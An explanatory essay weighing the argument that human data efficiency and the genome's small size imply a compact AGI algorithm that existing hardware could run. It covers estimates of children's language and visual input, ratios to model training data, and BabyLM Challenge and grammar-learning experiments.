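# Human data efficiency, the size of the genome, and whether existing hardware suffices for AGI

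## The argument in steps and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including learning unfamiliar jobs without outside help. Much of the effort to build one goes into large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text. Companies train these models on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, while people become competent at ordinary work after hearing and reading a tiny fraction as much. The human genome, the inherited DNA that guides the growth of the body and brain, is also far smaller than the file that holds a large model. Some writers infer from these facts that a short and efficient learning algorithm must exist, and that today's computers could run an AGI if programmers knew that algorithm.

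The reasoning has five steps:

1. A person becomes generally competent on far less data than a large AI model.
2. The genome is too small to have supplied the missing data as stored knowledge.
3. So a compact learning procedure explains the difference.
4. The brain's computation is within reach of existing chips.
5. So the right algorithm would make existing hardware enough for AGI.

Steps 1 to 3 concern amounts of data and the length of a description. Computation does not come up until step 4, so a reader can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion about hardware. Several people who find the genome argument convincing take roughly this position.

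### Who has argued for it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave an early version of the argument in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge. He argued that the genome is so small that it can specify only a modest starting program, and that the brain's wiring then organises itself as the person interacts with the world. John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, drew a similar lesson in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), where he estimated that the code for AGI would be a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, has said he would not be surprised if people eventually found a way to run AGI on a home computer from 1995. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest modern version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and guesses that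 a single gaming graphics card would be enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel defends the half of the argument about data but draws no conclusion about hardware.

These writers do not all argue the same way. Byrnes bases his argument on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he stresses that nobody knows how it works. For readers who doubt his view of the cortex, he argues instead that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and that people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and computers, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

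Yudkowsky, by contrast, does not rely on step 4. In a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he rejects estimates of AGI's computing needs that start from biology. He draws a comparison with energy. People and AI systems both consume watts, but in such different ways that knowing how much one uses doesn't help to predict how much the other uses, and he expects the same to hold for computation. An error in the estimates of the brain's computation would therefore damage Byrnes's case but not Yudkowsky's. However, Yudkowsky's case is very hard to check. He says he has specific ideas about how to build AGI but is unwilling to publish them because he thinks a correct theory would do harm.

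### What counts as AGI

The five steps set a high bar for AGI, which must do unfamiliar jobs without outside help. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that could write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. In his 2025 essay he judged existing systems to be nowhere near that. Carmack sets a much lower bar for what he calls signs of life. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* (2022), he described a system that learns from a favourite television show and video game about as well as a toddler with a learning disability, and he thought engineers could manage the rest from there.

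People disagree about whether the systems of 2026 already qualify as AGI, partly because they set different bars for it. Developers can gather training data for common office tasks in advance, and Patel expects great economic value from that even if models never learn from as little data as people do. A system trained this way could do well on many professional tasks and still fail a test that requires it to learn a new job unaided.

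### Data, computation and information

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average slightly shorter than an English word. "House" is usually one token, but a rare compound may take three or four. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the network, often compared with a synapse, the connection between two neurons. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of data. Developers then train the model further for particular skills.

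Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to get there. One learner can be more sample efficient than another without being more compute efficient. Suppose one chess student studies ten games for forty hours each, another studies four hundred games for an hour each, and they become equally strong. The first student used a fortieth of the data but spent the same total time thinking.

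Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day. Running an AGI at human speed requires a certain number of FLOP/s, whereas training one requires a certain total number of FLOP, which a slower machine can also reach given more time.

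Lifetime compute is the corresponding total for a human brain, meaning all the computation it performs from birth to adulthood. It equals the brain's rate in FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 570 million seconds in eighteen years. A machine as fast as the brain would need eighteen years to perform that many operations. Two hundred such machines could do it in about 33 days if the work divided perfectly among them, which it rarely does.

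Step 2 compares amounts of information, measured in bits and bytes. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a byte is eight bits. Twenty such questions can single out one item among about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Figures for the genome range from 23 million bytes, which is Kurzweil's figure after removing repetition, to the 3 gigabytes that Patel quotes. Patel says the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, or trillions of bytes.

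A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever a learner assumes or favours before it sees the data in question. Someone who assumes that berries on the same bush taste alike will expect the rest to be sour after biting into one sour berry. That assumption takes one short sentence to write down, and it saves many tastings. Some priors are innate, meaning that a person has them through inheritance and development, and others come from earlier experience.

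The berry bush example shows a limit on what step 2 can establish. A genome too small to store the missing data could still hold assumptions that make most of that data unnecessary. Patel allows for this, suggesting that evolution found good hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a system learns) and good loss functions (the rules that score its errors), and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. The "compact learning procedure" of step 3 therefore has to include better rules for changing connections, good inherited assumptions, well-chosen rewards, and mixtures of these. Step 3 also assumes that nothing else explains the gap, such as the sights and sounds that a count of words leaves out.

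### Three comparisons that people often mix

One comparison is between the number of words or tokens that a newborn and a model with random parameters each take in before becoming competent. It assumes that both start from nothing. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood and that the difference is close to a million-fold. The usual objection is that a newborn does not start from nothing, because evolution has been at work for billions of years. Step 2 is the reply to that objection, so this comparison depends on the genome argument.

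Another argument compares how much teaching educated people and pretrained models need to learn a new skill. A programmer who knows several languages can learn another without a large team of teachers, and Patel points out that most people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Yet he reports that companies still hire hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes for pretrained models. Evolution is a weaker explanation for this gap, since pretraining was supposed to be the model's substitute for it. But the hiring figures are only a rough measure of how much data a model needs. A company wants one model to serve every customer reliably, so it may buy far more examples than the model needs to match one competent employee. Models can also learn some tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, and this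 ability isn't reflected in a count of training data.

Learning to drive shows how easily the data needed to add a skill gets confused with the data needed to learn from nothing. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to add the skill, but including the previous sixteen years of seeing and moving gives a figure much closer to what learning from nothing would take. Patel includes those years and still finds that the developers of self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager.

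Neither comparison measures the computation spent per thing learned. If a learner takes in D tokens and performs c operations for each, its total computation is

C = D × c.

A learner with a million tokens and 10¹² operations per token uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same as a learner with a billion tokens and 10⁹ operations per token. Step 1 is only about the amount of data, D, which differs a thousand-fold between these two learners.

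The human value of c could be large. A childhood lasts about 570 million seconds, so 200 million tokens works out to nearly three seconds of whole-brain activity per token. Much of that activity goes into seeing, moving and sleeping, so the amount used for language is smaller. Even so, people may learn from few words by doing a lot of processing on each one. There are signs that machine training is wasteful too. Patel notes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has a model generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. Working out which learner uses less computation overall requires an estimate of the brain's operations per second, which word counts can't provide.

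### From a compact algorithm to existing hardware

A short program can require an enormous amount of computation. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a few pages, but no existing computer could finish running it. Carmack observes that the source code for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, runs to thousands of lines, yet OpenAI needed a large cluster of processors to train it. He likewise describes the brain as a simple program exploited at massive scale. Compact learning procedures therefore already exist, and the ones in use today need a lot of hardware. Step 3 has to mean a procedure that is compact and also needs little data, which still leaves open how much computation it would need.

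Carmack treats the two questions separately in his own forecasts. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive, but that anyone who stole the drive would still have to build the right data centre and give the AGI a suitable education. He guessed that a human-level AGI would at first need thousands of GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation), although the same machines might run 128 copies at once. He also saw memory and the connections between chips as limits. He estimated that a calculation spread over a million phones might run at a thousandth of its speed on a thousand GPUs in one building. A year later he expected sufficient hardware to become commonly available within a decade, which implies that it was not yet commonly available in 2023.

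A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing hardware for AGI and only the algorithm is missing. Kurzweil in effect predicted one, since he expected $1,000 to buy enough computation to emulate a human brain by 2020 but the software to arrive only around 2030. Whether there is an overhang today depends partly on whose hardware counts. Large companies already had the thousands of GPUs in Carmack's guess in their data centres in 2022, so on his figures they may have had enough hardware, while the owner of a home computer did not. If Byrnes's guess is right, a home computer would be enough for both training and running AGI, and he expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then train such a system from scratch.

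An overhang would not mean that AGI is close, since someone still has to find the algorithm. Yudkowsky allowed a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, for this in his remark about the 1995 computer. An obvious objection to Byrnes is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but he points to wheels on suitcases, a simple idea that came late. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize and may have a short proof. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they give no reason to think that this algorithm would run on a small machine. For that, Byrnes relies on his estimate of what the brain computes.

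## How much data a person and a model take in

The usual figure for the language a child takes in is 100 million words by about age 13. It comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in which researchers train language models on a child-sized amount of text. The organisers started from a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which makes 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

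The yearly range is based on recordings of 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area. Children aged 2 to 48 months wore a small recorder for whole days, and software estimated how many words adults spoke near them. The average was about 12,300 words in a twelve-hour day, or 4.5 million a year and 58 million over thirteen years, so 100 million is a generous count of adult speech. But the software left out television and other children's speech, and the analysis stopped at age four. The estimate for a ten-year-old therefore extends the rate for younger children and adds nothing for reading. An hour of reading at 200 words a minute would add 12,000 words, nearly as many as the recorded children heard from adults in a day.

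Other researchers use higher figures. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives about 10 million words a year for a child learning English, and *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a million words a month as a soft upper limit for an American child. Up to age 18, those rates give 180 million and 216 million words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and reaches a similar total of 200 million tokens. His rate is about twice the Denver average but within the range of 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour that *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* gives for home studies of young children.

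*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, gives a deliberately extreme estimate of 105 million words by a child's fourth birthday, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. Its author considers this absurdly high and expects the true number to be at least ten times lower. The Denver average gives 18 million, about a sixth of the essay's figure.

Families differ more than these averages do. In recordings of another group of two- to four-year-olds, the number of adult words per day ranged from 3,177 in one family to 45,478 in another. Over eighteen years, the lower rate would come to 21 million words and the higher rate to 299 million.

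### The ratio to a model's training text

Some developers publish the size of their training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly the same amount for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The table compares the ends of that range with the human counts, using the common conversion of four tokens to three words.

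| Human count | Tokens | Model with 15 trillion | Model with 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least talkative family, to age 18 | 28 million | 540,000 times more | 1.4 million times more |
| Denver average, to age 13 | 78 million | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| BabyLM convention, to age 13 | 133 million | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| Patel, to adulthood | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| A million words a month, to age 18 | 288 million | 52,000 | 140,000 |
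| Most talkative family, to age 18 | 398 million | 38,000 | 100,000 |

A large open model is trained on about a hundred thousand times more language than a person hears and reads, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" requires a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. This is possible, since he puts the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions, but it isn't the middle of his range.

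Papers about BabyLM often give a much smaller gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times. That was about right for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but it is out of date for newer models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, repeat this range next to figures of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for a child, which differ by a factor of 150,000.

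The gap has grown because developers have trained models on more text, while children hear about as much as they did before. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words, only 33 times the BabyLM figure. The ratio reflects how much text developers chose to use, not the minimum needed for a given skill. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can also write in dozens of languages and recall facts from more professions than anyone could study. The ratio therefore doesn't measure sample efficiency, which compares learners at the same level of performance.

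The human count also depends on the level of performance being compared. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) cites evidence that children are sensitive to the structure of questions such as "What did the student read?" by about 18 months. At the Denver rate, a child of that age has heard about 7 million words, so the BabyLM figure overstates the child's data for this piece of grammar more than tenfold. A count that stops at age 13 is too low for competence in an adult job.

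### Adding what a child sees

Words are a tiny part of what a child perceives. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data has reached the brain of a four-year-old. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

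2,000,000 × 10 bytes/s × 57,600,000 s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

For a language model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

Samuel Knoche, who writes about machine learning, reworked the estimate in June 2026 and extended it to age 12, or about 200 million waking seconds. His largest change was to use a laboratory measurement for the rate per fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, placed guinea-pig retina on a grid of electrodes, showed it motion from natural scenes and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The average rate was between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. Ten bits a second per fibre is an eighth of the ten bytes LeCun assumed. Knoche also assumed the second eye adds only 20 per cent,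 because both eyes see nearly the same scene.

On the model's side he used 40 trillion tokens and changed the size of a token. Two bytes, or 16 bits, is the space that a token takes up in storage. Much of any text is predictable from what comes before it, however, and a common estimate is that English carries about one bit of new information per letter. A token of four letters then carries about 4 bits. The totals become:

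- vision to age 12: 1.2 × 10⁷ bits/s × 2 × 10⁸ s = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- text: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

The child's visual input then contains about 15 times as much information as the text. The same corrections reduce LeCun's figure for a four-year-old from 57 times to about 4.

The ratio of 15 could easily be too high or too low. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists measurements in guinea pigs that average 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of cells, and measurements in rabbits of 2 to 3 bits a second in response to flashing spots. Those rates would give a ratio anywhere from 3 to 32. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits a second leave the retina in total, which would make the child's vision and the text about equal.

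### Raw, compressed and useful bits

A photograph of a blank white wall can take up several megabytes of raw bits if the file records every pixel. The words "all white", plus the dimensions, describe the same picture in a few bytes, which is roughly its compressed size. A decorator checking whether the wall needs another coat of paint wants only a yes or a no, so for that purpose the photograph holds one useful bit.

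LeCun's estimate is close to a count of raw bits, while Knoche's counts the bits left after the retina has removed much of the repetition and sent the rest to the brain. Neither is a count of useful bits. Even Knoche's includes plenty of repetition over longer periods, because a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the smaller number measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't raise the rate, because the text stays the same. Tasks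 that involve movement, perception and memory have similar rates.

The next table multiplies several of these rates by 200 million waking seconds and compares the totals with the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text. The rates for light on the retina, the visual cortex (the part of the brain that first processes sight) and awareness come from *The restless brain*.

| What the rate measures | Bits per second | Total by age 12, compared with the text |
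|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10¹⁰ | 12,500 times more |
| All the senses | 10⁹ | 1,250 times more |
| Optic nerves, in Knoche's estimate | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 15 times more |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 80 times less |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | at least 8,000 times less |
| Behaviour | 10 | 80,000 times less |

Depending on the row, the child has either far more data than the model or far less. The bottom row happens to be close to the ratio for words, but doesn't confirm it. A person can learn from sights unrelated to what they are doing, as when a child eating breakfast learns something about water by watching rain run down a window, so 10 bits a second isn't a ceiling on learning. But the figure does show that a huge stream of sensation can serve a small amount of behaviour, so a large raw total is weak evidence that the child had much to learn from.

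Training text needs a similar discount. A model that learns to draft contracts gets little help from the football results in its training data, and there is no agreed way to count the useful bits in either a person's data or a model's. A child can also learn more from each observation by choosing what to observe, for instance by dropping a cup to see what happens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, says that such active learning could in theory explain the whole gap but probably doesn't, because the things children choose to explore don't look especially informative.

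Patel instead converts sensory input into tokens and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. At 100 billion, that is about 260 tokens per waking second, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had 150 times as much data. When only words were counted, his figures gave a ratio of 75,000. Counting sensory input therefore closes most of the gap by his estimate and all of it by Knoche's. The two differ mainly in how much of each visual scene they treat as data.

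### Models that learn from images and video

LeCun compared a child who sees with a model trained only on text. Many leading models now also learn from images, and some from video. The 40 trillion tokens that Meta reports for Llama 4 Scout include images and video, so treating them all as text at 4 bits each gives only a rough estimate of how much data the model took in.

Hours are easier to compare than bits when a system learns mainly from cameras or physical movement. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 56,000 hours, so one million hours equals about 18 such childhoods. According to Patel, robotics companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't build robots that do complex, open-ended tasks.

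The ratios for driving span a wider range. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion using its driver-assistance software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances take about 7 million and 330 million hours. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours, so the fleets have roughly 80 and 4,000 times as many hours of experience. Neither ratio is exact, because the companies don't train on every mile and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both suggest that machines with plenty of visual data can still need more of it than people do.

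### Evidence from blind and deafblind people

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), citing work by Pérez-Pereira and Castro and by Campbell and colleagues, concludes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty. This evidence from language learning suggests that the volume of visual data doesn't explain why people can manage with so few words. If it did, people born blind should need many more words or end up much less capable. The paper also reports that researchers have linked visual grounding (connecting words with things in view) to faster learning. Sight therefore seems to speed up language learning without being necessary for it.

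There is less evidence for claims about general intelligence. Patel writes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, but he cites no study. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the more qualified claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The claim about language is hard to reconcile with the findings on blind children. Grouping blind and deaf people together may explain some of the conflict. A deaf child whose parents sign has a full language from birth, while one whose family doesn't sign may have little access to any language for years. Poor results in the second child would show the effect of missing language rather than missing sound.

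Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens and still become fully competent. This is plausible, since they miss most overheard speech, but he gives no count, and signed conversations also contain language.

People who are both deaf and blind are a harder test, though there is less evidence about them. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her case shows that a person can reach a high level of education with almost no sight or sound after infancy. But she was one exceptional person, and she could see and hear before her illness. At the Denver rate, she would have heard about 7 million words by then. People deafblind from birth would be a better test, but they are rare, and the conditions that cause deafblindness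 often cause other disabilities too.

How much these cases prove depends on how much data blindness removes. Byrnes thinks, without having checked the figure closely, that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of what the senses send to the brain. If so, blind children lose nearly all of that data but very little ability, so its volume can't be what makes people efficient learners. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might supply as much data as vision. In that case a blind child still receives about 15 times the information in the text, and these cases are much weaker evidence. Blind children also handle objects, move around and find out what happens when things fall or break. Such experience may be essential for learning from few words, even if a fairly small amount is enough.

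## What models learn from a child's amount of language

Researchers can compare models with children more closely than word counts allow by training a model on about as much language as a child gets and then testing it. Any shortfall must then come from the learner, the kind of text, or something children have besides words. Researchers running these experiments are also searching directly for the procedure in step 3, at least for language, because anyone who had a learning algorithm as sample efficient as a child's could prove it by matching people on the tests.

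### How the BabyLM Challenge works

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, entrants train models on roughly a child's amount of language. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words, the conventional estimate for a child of about 13, and the Strict-Small track allows at most 10 million. The organisers supply text, but entrants may assemble their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word collection for 2025 contained 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Wikipedia in simple English. The rest was mostly other dialogue. The first collection was less like a child's experience, and *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) puts its developmentally plausible share at 39 per cent, compared with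 70 per cent the following year.

Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. A Strict model may process a billion words in total, which allows ten passes through its text, and a Strict-Small model may process 100 million. In earlier rounds extra passes raised scores, which favoured teams with more computers. Ten passes is still more repetition than a child gets, since a child hears most sentences once.

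The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes an item if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50 per cent. EWoK tests world knowledge by changing the context and checking whether the model's plausibility ratings change with it. In Entity Tracking, the model reads a description of objects going in and out of boxes and must say what a given box now contains. Other tests check whether a model can answer questions about a passage after some further training, and whether the words it assigns low probability are the ones that slow human readers down.

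### Grammar scores and what raised them

The table shows the percentage of BLiMP items that various models got right. The figures come from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which gives two conflicting scores for GPT-BERT at the smaller size.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design from 2019 | 66 | 75 |
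| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 73 | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 71 or 81 | 86 |
| 2025 winners on language tasks | 71 | 77 |

An individual adult agrees with BLiMP's answer key about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of 20 adults agrees 96 per cent of the time. The best BabyLM entries therefore come within a few points of an individual adult. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text, which means that BLiMP is a poor measure of what models gain from extra text. On the tests of understanding, the same entries fell short of both Llama and people.

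Most of the learning happens early. MiniBERTa scored 59 per cent after one million words, gained 14 points from the next nine million and only 7 from the following ninety million. Better methods can replace some of this data. With 10 million words, ELC-BERT matched the score MiniBERTa reached with 100 million. However, the two models learned from different text, and the 2023 rules let entrants repeat their training text without limit.

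The winning methods changed the design of the network or what it predicts. An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the words before it, while a masked model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT does both with one network. The 2025 winner on language tasks in Strict-Small was a masked model that concentrated on the words that were hardest for it to predict. A related approach called masked diffusion won in the Strict track. The human-likeness prize in Strict-Small went to a mixture of experts, a network divided into modules.

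Progress has been slow, however. No Strict entry in 2025 beat the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit on repetition. GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the winning entry averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the previous year's method by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

Many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which presents easy material first, as parents and schools do. It was the most popular approach again in 2025. Teams have ordered their text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but none of these orders improved scores consistently. Choosing practice material based on the model's own errors or progress has worked better, but parents generally don't choose what to say that way. The weak results from ordering text count against the simple explanation that children learn efficiently because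 they hear language in a helpful order, though only for learners built like these networks.

Among the 2025 entries in the two text tracks, Charpentier and colleagues also saw no strong relationship between a team's training FLOP and its results. This finding applies only to the narrow range of compute that the limit on repetition allows, and the relationship was much stronger in the previous round.

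### The 2026 round

The contest's fourth round includes a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare ten of the leading Strict-Small models on the public leaderboard of 8 September, before any official awards. Their own entry, which they say an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed autonomously, came first with an overall score of 42.25. This score averages accuracies with measures of human-likeness that use quite different scales, so it isn't the percentage of English that a model understands.

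The separate tests give a clearer picture:

- On BLiMP the ten models scored between 67 and 73 per cent.
- On Entity Tracking they scored between 17 and 29. The 2025 version offered five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20.
- On a test of everyday physical common sense they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing scores 37.5.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the organisers announced the test of physical common sense shortly before the deadline, so teams had little chance to prepare. Even so, scores this close to guessing suggest that 10 million words taught the models almost nothing about how people use objects. Results for grammar in the larger Strict track are better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives a top English BLiMP score of 80.75 per cent on 6 May, down from 86 per cent in 2024. The new limit on repetition may account for some of that drop.

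*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) improved on its baseline in the multilingual track by 11 points, partly by using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The resulting model ranked first in the track when it was submitted. But the large model had learned to summarise and translate from a vast amount of other text, none of which counts towards the word limit. Children also learn from people who know much more than they do, so this kind of teaching isn't unrealistic, but the entry is weak evidence that a model can learn a language from a child's amount of data without such help.

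### Transcripts from individual children

BabyLM gives every team the same amount of text and compares methods, whereas *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) kept the methods fixed and varied the text. It used transcripts of home videos recorded from a young child's viewpoint by 20 English-speaking families with children aged roughly six months to three years. One family's transcripts came to about 1,000 tokens, the largest family's to 726,000, and all 20 families' together to 2.8 million.

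The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT on each family's transcripts, on mixtures from several families and on the whole collection, repeating each run five times with different random starting points. They removed any test item containing a word that never appeared in the transcripts. These are the results for the larger GPT-2:

| Test | Average single family | All 20 families | Guessing |
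|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (pairs of simple sentences) | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with people) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Passing properties from a category to its members | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

Training on twenty times as much text raised grammar scores by 12 points, improved knowledge of word meaning slightly and did not measurably improve world knowledge. But the transcripts are only samples of what the children heard. Even combined, they contain fewer words than an average child hears in a year, and the largest family's transcripts contain about two months' worth. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would acquire world knowledge from everything a child hears.

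Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple conversations written by GPT-4, a large OpenAI model. Scores on all four tests rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. As with *Qwenfant*, the text was written by a model that had itself received far more training. The artificial conversations may cover more topics than talk at home, which is mostly about the things in front of the child. A parent who says "put it in the oven" doesn't need to explain that ovens are hot. So words can convey world knowledge, but ordinary talk to small children seems to contain little of it, and children presumably learn much of it by looking and touching.

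The families' transcripts also differed in quality. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's 101,000 tokens scored 58.7 per cent on grammar, while one trained on another family's 570,000 tokens scored 56.0. Repeated runs on the same transcripts differ by two or three points, so this difference is weak evidence, but across all the datasets the amount of text alone did not predict the scores. Varied grammar and strong links between neighbouring words were also associated with higher scores.

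Parents in the study filled in vocabulary checklists about every three months, so the researchers could test whether the models learn words as children do. The words that a model could predict more easily tended to be ones that children learn earlier. But a simple count of how often people say a word predicted the age at which children learn it at least as well as the models did.

### Which parts of grammar seem to need a prior

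Linguists have argued since the 1960s that children hear too little language to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. This argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, usually rests on constructions that are rare in speech to children and make up little of BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the experiments that test these constructions directly.

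Yes-or-no questions are the classic case. "Mary does like her bike" becomes "Does Mary like her bike?", and a learner could explain this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?", while moving the first one gives the nonsensical "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, then on questions that fit both rules, and tested them on questions that separate the two. A transformer, the design behind current language models, preferred the correct rule only 26 per cent of the time, and an older design called an LSTM preferred it 15 per cent of the time.

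The networks also did poorly on sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?", in which one question word supplies the missing object of two verbs. They scored 31 and 49 per cent on choosing between such sentences and ungrammatical versions. Their scores differed more on the related "Which article did you file and read?", where the transformer scored 69 per cent and the LSTM 21.

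More text of the same kind didn't solve the problem. PoSH-Bench is a 2026 test built from constructions that figure in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on it after training on 10 million words of mostly spoken language, and 69 per cent after 50 million. On forming questions, it stayed barely above chance whatever the amount of text. Another test measures whether a network generalises from grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb, or from superficial ones, such as whether "the" comes before "a". On a scale from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical), ELC-BERT scored 0.10 after 100 million words, and most entries that year scored below zero.

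Subject–verb agreement and similar patterns therefore seem to need at most a weak prior specific to language, because general-purpose networks learn much of them from 10 million words. Rules that depend on how phrases nest inside one another seem harder to learn, because a simpler wrong rule fits almost all the training text, and a network without a prior favoring the right rule learns the wrong one. Enough text can evidently make up for a missing prior, since current chatbots form these questions correctly. The prior could also be short. "Rules apply to phrases, not to positions in the sentence" takes one line to state, like the assumption about the berry bush, but the length of that line doesn't show how much genetic information it would take to build the prior into a brain.

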